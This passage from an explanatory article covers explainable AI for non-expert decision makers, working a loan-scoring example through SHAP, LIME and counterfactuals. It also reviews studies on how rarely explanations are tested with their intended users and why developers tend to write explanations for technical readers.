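# Explainable AI for non-experts: who explanations are built for, and what educated decision makers without technical training understand

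## What is a model explanation, and who is a non-expert decision maker?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops methods for describing why a machine learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. A machine learning model's rules come from data. For example, developers might train a model on a hundred thousand past loans to produce a formula that links what the bank knew about each borrower to whether the borrower repaid. The formula may contain millions of numbers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell noted in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that it is extremely hard to convey how such a model works to a layperson in a form they can reason with.

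Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the wish for such accounts back to the expert systems of early AI, programs that reasoned from explicit rules. An expert system could print the rule it had applied. Wachter and colleagues cite one that recommends a tax cut because the preconditions for a tax cut are high inflation and trade deficits, and both are present. A modern credit model has no such rule to print. Lundberg and Lee write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Such an explanation is an approximation and can misdescribe the model. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it reflects what the model computed.

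People who act on a model's output often had no part in building the model. For example, a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked, or a loan officer may open a file that includes a model's score. A *non-expert decision maker* uses a model's output to make decisions and usually has a university or professional education, but has no training in machine learning. "Non-expert" refers only to machine learning, and the same person may know more about medicine or credit than anyone who built the model.

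### One applicant, several explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and lends at 75 or above. The model uses only two inputs, income and payment record (how reliably the applicant has paid past bills). The average applicant scores 40. An applicant who earns £38,000 a year scores 70 and is refused. A loan officer has to decide whether to uphold the refusal, and the software offers her an explanation of the score.

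The most common kind is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit for one output. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, would report "income +17.5, payment record +12.5". LIME, the other widespread method, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and works differently. The software invents many applicants who resemble the real one, asks the model to score each of them, gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. In symbols, it looks for

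$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the bank's model, $g$ a candidate formula from a family $G$ of simple ones, $\pi_x$ the weight for closeness to applicant $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ the error that $g$ makes when it imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty for complexity. For this applicant LIME might report that each extra £1,000 of income goes with about 1.25 more points. That figure and SHAP's 17.5 both pass for "the importance of income", but the LIME figure is a slope near the applicant and the SHAP figure a share of her distance from the average.

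LIME's formula also depends partly on chance, because the software draws its imaginary applicants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A bar chart with one bar per input doesn't show the loan officer how much the results could vary from one sample to another.

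A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the output: "With an income of £42,000 and the same payment record, the score would have been 75 and the bank would have lent." Wachter and colleagues, who brought the idea into this field, ask for the smallest change that reaches the desired result. They add that several counterfactuals may be more helpful than a single one. The applicant might also reach 75 with a slightly smaller increase in income and another year of punctual payments, and the more useful option depends on what she can change. Hashemi and colleagues describe later work that takes this into account and rules out advice to change a fixed trait such as race.

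An *ICE curve* (for "individual conditional expectation") plots how one case's prediction changes as one input varies across its range and the others stay fixed. For the applicant, it would plot the score against income, passing through 70 at £38,000 and 75 at £42,000. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one such curve for every case in the data.

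A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image or text that most affected the output. The credit model reads no images, so this example uses a second, hypothetical bank model that sorts photographs of houses offered as security into "sound" and "run-down". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks pixels by their influence on the score for one class. The method computes how much the score would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and displays the size of that shift as brightness, without its direction. A bright patch on the roof therefore means that the "run-down" score is sensitive to those pixels, but does not show whether they pushed it up or down.

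Finally, the software could show *similar past cases*, such as three earlier applicants with comparable incomes and payment records, along with their scores and whether they repaid. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists prototypes (typical examples) among the possible building blocks of an explanation, and notes that one prototype can contain far more information than one feature. The loan officer can compare whole people, which is closer to how she already works, but she has to work out for herself in what respect the model treats them as alike.

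### How SHAP divides the points

SHAP's arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. SHAP treats the inputs as players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among them. An input's *Shapley value* is how much the expected score changes when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

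Someone who knows nothing about the applicant can only guess the average score, 40. Knowing her income alone raises the expected score to 50, and knowing her payment record alone raises it to 45. Knowing both raises it to 70, her actual score.

| Order | Income adds | Payment record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 − 40 = 10 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Payment record first | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 40 = 5 |
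| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them without input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score once the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half, so income gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 25 = 17.5 points.

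The two shares add up to exactly 30, the difference between 40 and 70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have this property and also meet two other conditions. The first is that an absent input gets a share of zero. The second is that an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input's contribution stays the same or grows. LIME's weights, with its original settings, are not guaranteed to meet all three conditions. This mathematical uniqueness helps a developer who has to choose a method, but it is not evidence of whether a loan officer will read the result correctly.

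For that, she needs to know at least three things that readers often miss. One is the *baseline*. The shares are measured from the average applicant's score of 40, not from the cut-off of 75, so both can be positive even though the bank refused the loan. To a reader who doesn't know this, the result looks like a contradiction. If the software measured from the average score of approved applicants instead, say 80, the shares for the same applicant and the same model would add up to −10, and at least one of them would be negative.

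The averaging over orders also makes "+17.5" easy to misread. If the bank did not know the applicant's income, her expected score would be 45, based on her payment record alone, rather than the 52.5 left after subtracting 17.5. Income adds 10 points when it comes first and 25 when it comes last, and 17.5 is the average. These amounts differ because the two inputs add 10 and 5 points separately but 30 together. The averaging assigns half of the extra 15 points to each input.

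The shares also describe the model, not the world. Income's 17.5 points are not evidence that higher pay makes people repay. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about their counterfactuals, which describe a system's beliefs, and these "need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a credit model also used star signs to judge applicants, a faithful explanation would include a share for star sign.

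The example also leaves out the fact that most models cannot run with an input left blank. The software has to fill the gap with values from elsewhere, and a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. If high earners tend to have clean payment records, the shortcut will average over combinations that hardly occur, such as a high income with a poor payment record. Hashemi and colleagues name the independence assumption, along with the neglect of cause and effect, as the main concern about SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's definition does not require independence, which comes in only with the approximations that make the calculation feasible. These approximations are hard to avoid because 20 inputs already produce more than a million groups to evaluate.

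### One decision or the whole model

Everything the loan officer has seen so far, including the shares and the curve, concerns one applicant. A *local explanation* is an account of one prediction, and a *global explanation* is an account of the model's behaviour over all cases, such as "across all applicants, payment record moves the score more than income does". People who have to accept or reject a single recommendation need a local explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a rejected loan application as their example of local explanation, and suggest that global explanations matter more when the aim is to gain scientific knowledge or detect bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some local explanation in almost all the studies they reviewed.

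It is risky to draw conclusions about the whole model from a local explanation, or about a single case from a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation can be faithful near one case without being faithful elsewhere. Income had the larger share for this applicant, but the order may be reversed for the next. In the other direction, Goldstein and colleagues built an artificial data set in which one input raises the outcome for about half the cases and lowers it equally steeply for the rest. The standard global chart, a partial dependence plot, is the average of all the ICE curves, and it was nearly flat for this data. A reader would have concluded that the input hardly mattered, although it strongly affected the outcome in every case.

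### What the reader knows and what the reader has to do

Whether an explanation is clear depends on who is looking at it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that the question is always to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is. The original LIME paper makes a similar point. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning practitioners may cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), and guess that laypeople may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted features.

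"Layperson" is too coarse a term for these decision makers. Ziadeh and Knoche separate three kinds of knowledge and ask every study to report all of them. The first is AI background, meaning training or work experience in machine learning. The second is domain expertise, or knowledge of the field in which the decision falls, such as credit or medicine. The third is skill in data analysis, or at least ease with averages, probabilities and charts. A person can have any combination of the three. An epidemiologist may be strong in statistics and medicine but never have trained a model, and the engineer who built a credit model may have no experience of lending. Other schemes blur these distinctions. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, sort target users into AI novices, data experts and AI experts, with no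 separate category for domain expertise.

A person's role is also distinct from their technical knowledge. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found model builders, model breakers and model consumers in industry. For a decision about a person, the useful division is between the *developer* who builds the model, the *decision maker* who acts on its output, and the *decision subject* about whom the decision is made. They want different things from the same explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical model that relied on patients' ID numbers. This flaw in the data would be very hard to spot from the predictions alone but easy to spot in a list of feature weights, and a developer who sees that list knows what to repair. For Wachter and colleagues, the decision subject may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one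 next time. A decision maker such as a loan officer has to judge whether the model is wrong in the case in front of her, and she may have five minutes to do it.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes people by what they know and in which context, and by their goals, from long-term aims down to single tasks. In these terms, the educated professional is a decision maker with considerable domain expertise and no AI background, who may have any level of comfort with statistics. That level matters because baselines and averages over orders are statistical ideas more than AI ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected expertise to change what people want to see. Their hypothesis, which they offered for testing, was that domain experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

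### Feeling informed, understanding, and deciding well

If the bank gives its loan officers SHAP charts, it could measure at least three different things to find out whether the charts help.

*Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand, usually on a rating scale, such as 1 to 7 for the statement "I understand why this applicant scored 70". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines a related measure, explanation satisfaction, as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and includes rating items on qualities such as completeness and usefulness. Perceived understanding is easy to collect and still popular. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of texts that a language model writes to accompany XAI charts for managers and other end users, measured perceived understanding, perceived trust, perceived helpfulness and the time people spent on the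 page.

*Comprehension* is how well people answer questions about an explanation or a model that have right and wrong answers. One such question is "What would the expected score be if the bank knew only the payment record?", and 52.5 is a wrong answer. Researchers often measure comprehension by *forward simulation*, in which participants see an input with its explanation and predict what the model will do. Forward simulation measures only part of what people mean by understanding. In an experiment with 200 people reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

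*Decision quality* is whether people decide better with the explanation than without it. Researchers usually measure accuracy and time, and to measure accuracy they must know the right answer, such as which past borrowers repaid. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is *overreliance*. An officer can make good decisions without understanding the explanation, since if she approves whatever the model approves, she will be right as often as the model is. Comprehension does not guarantee good decisions either, because an officer may read every bar in the chart correctly and still be unable to tell from it whether 70 is the wrong score.

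There is evidence that these outcomes diverge in practice. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Participants were more satisfied with the explanations, and thought them more powerful, when they had performed well, regardless of the explanations' quality. Ratings may therefore partly reflect how well people did on the task. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy.

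Few studies allow a direct comparison. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. By its listing, 22 measured subjective understanding and 25 measured objective understanding, but only nine measured both, and only three of those nine also measured how well people and AI performed together. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) says that studies of non-experts typically measure task performance, calibration of trust, or self-reported understanding and trust, and does not list tests of comprehension among these measures.

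### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers also differ in whom they test and on what task. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels, which cut across the three outcomes.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with real users doing the real task, or part of it. For example, loan officers would decide on actual applications with and without SHAP charts, and the researcher would count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the researcher to compare how much the charts help with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive because the participants are highly trained people with other work to do.

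*Human-grounded evaluation* uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The first task measures participants' impressions, while the other two measure comprehension. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "human-grounded" alone which of these a study measured.

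In *functionally grounded evaluation*, or functional evaluation for short, a computer scores the explanation without human participants. The score measures a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses or how closely it imitates the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with humans have validated the class of model. They also accept it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical.

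The user test in Lundberg and Lee's own paper is human-grounded. They told online participants how a simple sickness score works (2 points for fever and cough together, 5 for either alone, otherwise 0) and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. The answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a third attribution method. The participants already knew the rule, so the experiment supports the claim that SHAP divides credit roughly as people do when they understand a model. A loan officer, by contrast, has to use the shares to understand a model she has never seen.

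## How often are explanations tested on the people meant to use them?

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP's arithmetic on people, but most papers on explainable AI (XAI) report no such test. Estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to about a third. Much of this variation comes from what each reviewer counted as an XAI paper and how they searched for human studies.

The best-known estimate, that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI (XAI) test their explanations on people, is also one of the lowest. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, for which Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian for three months on two searches of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. The first search found 18,254 English-language papers, excluding reviews, whose title or abstract contained a term such as "XAI" or "interpretable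 machine learning". The second kept the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase that suggests a test with people, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people with a background in XAI scored each of these. They set 16 aside as off topic, including philosophical arguments about explainability, and found that 128 of the other 237 included some test of their explanations on people. The 0.7% is those 128 papers as a share of the original 18,254.

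Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected far more, guessing 40%, or perhaps 30% if they were feeling pessimistic.

### How far to trust the 0.7%

The figure is probably much too low, because the second search was narrow. It looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It didn't include "user study", the field's usual name for an experiment of this kind. The team therefore counted a paper as untested, without anyone reading it, if its abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 radiologists" but used none of the listed phrases.

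This excluded about 18,000 papers. Suh and colleagues nevertheless write that among every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight offer evidence from a human evaluation. Their data cannot support this, since all 128 papers they found with such evidence did mention humans.

Other reviewers found more studies by searching differently. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, searched three databases using terms that included "user study" and "user survey", and ended up with 220 papers that had asked people about AI explanations. That is 92 more than Suh's team found, although they searched in July 2022, almost three years before the Suh paper appeared. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers from only nine conferences over five years. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot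 Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers Suh's team collected, they would make up 3.3% of them, but the two teams collected their papers separately and nobody has published the overlap.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the true share would be only 7%. This seems right, but the total number of papers they divide by has problems too. The first search would also pick up a hospital team's paper on running SHAP on its own patient data, or an essay on transparent AI in government, and it isn't obvious that either should include a user test. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming that about 6% of the whole collection was off-topic, the same proportion as in the 253 papers they read, and the result barely changed. But those 253 were in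 the sample because their abstracts mentioned something like a test with people, and such papers probably present an XAI method more often than the rest do.

Reviewers who read smaller collections in full mostly report higher shares of papers with user testing. The exception is the oldest count, which Suh and colleagues took as their model. In 2017 Miller, Howe and Sonenberg did what they called a light scan of the literature, covering 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI, and found that none had tested anything on people. Only four cited relevant work from the social sciences, and one built a model on it. Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found that 17 had no user testing. The most cited count comes from Nauta and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences.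 One in five had evaluated its method with users, and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone.

The figures of one in five and 0.7% therefore conflict less than they seem to. One in five is the better estimate for papers that present a method at a leading conference, and a few percent is a reasonable guess for all papers that mention XAI in their abstracts. By either estimate, a bank that picks an explanation method from the literature will usually find no published evidence that anyone outside the development team understood the method's output.

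The most solid result in Suh and colleagues' paper comes from the team's reading rather than its search. The team read the 237 papers whose abstracts used the language of human evaluation, and 109 of them had no human evaluation of the explanations. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others trained a model on data from people, or compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. In the bank's case, comparing output with earlier labels would be like checking SHAP charts against reasons that loan officers had already written down for their decisions. The comparison would show whether the charts resemble the officers' reasons, but no officer would have read a chart.

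### What the existing tests compare

Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the 607 papers they reviewed do not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations. They also conclude that most are not reproducible, do not discuss their limitations, and involve users and settings that bear little resemblance to real ones.

Suppose loan officers who see SHAP charts decide 80% of cases correctly. Without a baseline group that sees only the model's score, the bank cannot tell whether the charts raised that percentage, lowered it or had no effect.

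Comparing real explanations with placebo explanations, which have no useful content, separates the effect of the content from the effect of being given something to read. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a system that recommended healthy choices, in which placebo explanations increased people's trust in the system as much as real ones did. Without the placebo group, the increase would have seemed to come from the content. In *Beyond Satisfaction*'s own experiment with chess puzzles, however, people did significantly better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebo ones.

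Researchers also sometimes ask participants weak questions. According to Suh and colleagues, many of the 128 human evaluations amounted to asking people whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or which of two explanations was better when one had grammatical errors or flawed logic. The answers measure perceived understanding at best. So the 0.7% figure misses many studies and includes some that provide almost no evidence about comprehension or decisions.

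### Who the participants are

Thirteen of the 128 papers omit the number of participants. Many more omit the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether they knew the researchers. Suh and colleagues often found college students standing in for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists. When researchers did recruit specialists, they sometimes recruited only two or three.

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), a review, lists who evaluated which explanation methods. One study of SHAP, for example, had 46 general users. Another tested four methods on 506 general users, two data scientists and three specialists in human-computer interaction. A third used working professionals, nine air traffic controllers, and measured how acceptable and usable they found explanations from LIME, SHAP and one other method.

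Peters and Carman give the fullest breakdown. Of the 220 studies they reviewed, 152 were aimed only at lay users, including crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and students with no stated specialism. Another 23 were aimed only at technical experts. Just 14, or 6%, were aimed only at domain experts such as clinicians and lawyers, and nine more at a mix of domain and technical experts.

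These proportions show only whom researchers recruit, not whom they build explanations for. An explanation can be designed for technical readers even when it is tested on laypeople. A SHAP chart, for example, is designed for readers who already know that the shares start from an average, whether the person looking at it is an engineer, a student or a loan officer. If crowd workers fail to understand the chart, that is evidence about people with neither an AI background nor domain expertise. Computer science students who understand it may already have known what it leaves out. A loan officer differs from both groups. She knows lending, so she may notice that a payment record looks wrong when a crowd worker would not. She also has a queue of files and answers for her mistakes, which may make her read the chart more carefully or skip it altogether. It is therefore unclear whether results from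 students and crowd workers overstate or understate how well loan officers would understand the chart, which makes them hard to correct for.

Often researchers do not know which kind of participant they have. In 107 of the 152 lay-user studies, Peters and Carman found no sign that anyone had asked participants about a background in programming, computer science or machine learning. A survey described by Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, shows why that omission matters. For a master's project, Zofia Frackowiak asked students and research staff which highlightings best explained how a network had recognised animals in photographs. Across 148 completed surveys a method called ProtoPNet came first with 1,045 points, well ahead of one called ACE with 763. But Frackowiak had also asked about experience with XAI, and the respondents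 who had none preferred ACE. Without that question, the ranking would have pointed to the wrong method for non-experts. (It was a ranking of preferences, so it leaves open which method they would have understood better.)

Researchers nonetheless tend to write about people in general. Peters and Carman found at least one conclusion that went beyond the sample and its target population in 150 of the 220 papers (68%), and 194 papers gave no reason for their sample size. The coding was strict, since a single sentence with "users prefer" in place of "our participants preferred" was enough to count, so the 68% partly reflects a habit of academic prose. It is harder to excuse that 84 of the 107 lay-user studies that did not check technical background still drew general conclusions.

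Among the 126 quantitative papers, Peters and Carman found no statistically significant difference in sample size between those that drew general conclusions and those that didn't, although a difference did appear when they excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review. For learning what professionals understand, sample size matters less than who is sampled, because a study of 500 crowd workers gives a more precise estimate only about crowd workers.

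### Can a computed score replace participants?

Professionals are expensive to recruit, and functional evaluation doesn't require them. Stefanowski says functional evaluation currently dominates the XAI literature. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas and his co-authors used a language model to survey the XAI papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. They found a similar imbalance, with most papers proposing new methods and very few dealing with applications or evaluation. The shortage of user studies would matter much less if a higher computed score reliably meant better understanding.

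*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Baer, Zhang and colleagues, directly tests this for one kind of score. Correctness is their word for faithfulness. It is difficult to measure in a real model because nobody knows for certain what the model relied on, so the researchers didn't use one. They generated line charts that move up and down at random, and added to each one either a peak, which meant class A, or a valley, which meant class B, at a random position. They presented these labels as the decisions of an AI. The lines also had random bumps of about the same size, which made the added peak or valley hard to pick out by eye.

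Each chart had a coloured highlight in the style of a saliency map. A fully correct highlight covered exactly the stretch with the added peak or valley. The researchers made highlights less correct by sliding them sideways, so at 70% correctness nearly a third of the highlight lay over a meaningless part of the line. The highlight showed where to look but not which class the chart belonged to, so participants still had to work out that the shape underneath determined the class.

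The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 66 reported a technical background. Each saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards they described in their own words what they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of the highlight | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
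|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the explanations' correctness from 100% to 70% lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. Reducing it further to 55% lowered accuracy by another 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more (two extra errors in 20), which they had set beforehand as the smallest difference that mattered. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. The researchers think real XAI methods could plausibly differ by that much in correctness, so a developer who raises a method's score from 85% to 100% may not be helping its users.

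Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. Even with fully correct highlights, only 23 of the 51 graduates predicted at least 16 of the 20 test charts correctly, and many of the others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Correctness seems to have affected how many people recognized the pattern at all. Some of the lower scorers may have struggled with the format. When asked about the pattern, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighting, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and did not mention the line beneath it.

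Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed the problem. In the groups at 70% and 55% correctness, predictions were barely better than chance, yet 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Participants' ratings were at best moderately related to the accuracy of their predictions when the highlights were fully correct, and mostly unrelated otherwise.

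The experiment's design limits how far its results apply to working professionals. The charts were deliberately abstract so that participants could not use prior knowledge, whereas a radiologist can discount a highlight on the wrong organ. The researchers also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift, and had no group without explanations, so they cannot tell whether poor highlights misled people or just gave them no useful information. Still, earlier studies with real saliency maps support a similar conclusion. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites image experiments by Colin and colleagues that found no clear link between correctness scores and how well people predicted the AI. In some data sets, more correct maps went with worse predictions. The maps in those experiments also differed in appearance and complexity, which makes the effect of correctness hard to isolate, a problem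 Baer's team designed their study to avoid.

If the threshold is somewhere between 70% and 100%, functional evaluation would still be useful for screening out methods too inaccurate to help anyone. But nobody can yet say whether a real explanation, such as the SHAP chart on the loan officer's screen, is closer to the 85% condition or the 55% one. Baer's team could set correctness exactly because they had planted the answer themselves. For a real model, developers usually alter the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see how much the output changes, but different versions of this procedure can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods failed to recover all the features that mattered. These results led Guidotti to warn against relying on high fidelity, which means that an explanation's predictions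 closely match the model's.

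## Why do developers write explanations for technical readers?

Explanations often suit engineers better than loan officers, partly because a developer who relies on computed scores can finish an explanation method without meeting anyone who will use it. Engineers were also the main readers in early deployments, researchers tend to trust their own sense of what is clear, and machine learning conferences mostly publish new methods. The evidence for these causes is uneven.

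### Who read the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes early practice, based on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools yet. Most struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs, and one wondered whether 5 inputs might work as well as 60. The other interviews covered how organisations already used explanations. Machine learning engineers were the most common readers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The engineers mainly used explanations to check models before release.

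Of the eight deployments the researchers summarise, five were for engineers and three were for decision makers: loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. For all three groups of decision makers, the organisation judged explanations by their completeness (Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy), which requires only that the shares add up to the right total. The SHAP chart for the applicant who scored 70 would meet this requirement even if no loan officer could read it.

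Some explanations weren't suitable for anyone but technical readers. An insurer hoped to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow, and many of the drivers it identified were extreme cases who influenced everybody's price. Other organisations found that explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, partly because the models had picked up coincidental patterns. Such conflicts can help engineers repair the model but are of little use to customers.

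One firm turned Shapley values into sentences that a lender's support staff could use, like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", with the added explanation that age "positively correlated with the predicted outcome". Under the same template, a letter refusing a loan to the applicant in the example would attribute 58% of the decision to her income and call its effect positive. She would have no way of knowing that "positive" meant compared with the average applicant, not with the cut-off.

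XAI methods began only partly as debugging tools. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for people who want to understand or contest a decision, and Ribeiro and colleagues had laypeople in mind as well as engineers. The interviews suggest that organisations nevertheless used explanations mainly for debugging. However, these accounts come from the builders' side, since the people interviewed about deployments were executives, researchers, engineers and professors.

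The intended readership has since widened. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Srinivas and colleagues report a survey of 34 people, mostly academics, who had used XAI methods in a recent project. Respondents could name more than one audience, and 62% named machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% domain experts outside machine learning, and 29% non-experts. When explaining their choice of method, 53% cited easy implementation or good documentation, and only 24% cited a user-friendly interface. Later, 44% had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Many of these developers wanted to reach readers outside machine learning but chose a method for reasons that had little to do with those readers.

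### Researchers as their own readers

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that researchers write explanations for technical readers because they work from their own point of view. They borrow the software designer Alan Cooper's argument that programs are often hard to use because programmers design them for themselves. In explainable AI, they say, the people who understand the models best decide what counts as a good explanation, and these experts are poorly placed to notice what other people need.

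Their main example of what researchers overlook is that "why" questions usually contain a comparison. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may mean "rather than turning on the air conditioner". "Because he was hot" doesn't answer that question, since heat would explain either action. SHAP has the same problem. A loan officer with a refused application probably wants to know why the score was 70 rather than 75, but SHAP explains why it was 70 rather than the baseline of 40. A developer who knows about the baseline may not notice that the loan officer wants a different comparison.

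Miller and colleagues also draw on psychological research showing that people expect one or two selected causes instead of a complete list, and that they disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more probable ones. A developer who follows the second finding may produce explanations that people like better but describe the model less well.

There is little direct evidence that researchers rely on intuition. Miller and colleagues scanned one workshop's reading list and called the result only illustrative. In their table, four of the 14 relevant research papers had used data on human behaviour in their evaluations. They also single out the LIME paper for praise because Ribeiro and colleagues had used a series of experiments to work out how people judge explanations, without drawing on social science. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) repeats the claim that most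 XAI work rests solely on researchers' intuition, in wording very close to Miller's.

### Cost and publication

Time and money probably matter too, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Srinivas and colleagues suggest, only anecdotally, that machine learning researchers may avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive. This is especially plausible for studies with professionals, who would have to take time away from their patients or files to participate.

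Srinivas and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer yes-or-no questions about 617 conference papers. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% tested faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. Although 76% claimed a concrete practical benefit, the examples in that question were debugging models, improving their performance and finding coincidental patterns, which are all developers' tasks.

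These figures cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers reject user studies or researchers rarely submit them. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that reviewing is at least part of the problem, and ask reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Their count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say user studies are more common.

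### What 194 developers wrote for nurses and patients

Clear instructions to write for someone else might be enough to change technical explanations if developers wrote them only out of habit. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 194 graduate students on a course about machine learning and software engineering. Of these students, 63% had worked, interned or done research as data scientists, 51% had done so as software engineers, and 29% had held an industry job in one of these fields. The researchers regard them as representative of early-career developers.

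The scenario was a cheap device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A model rates the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or trained volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The researchers supplied a trained model and a set of eye images, and asked each participant to write web pages with a global explanation of the system and an individual explanation of a particular diagnosis. The task took about eight hours. Beforehand, participants had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab on explanations. This training mostly covered techniques such as LIME and briefly covered what different readers need.

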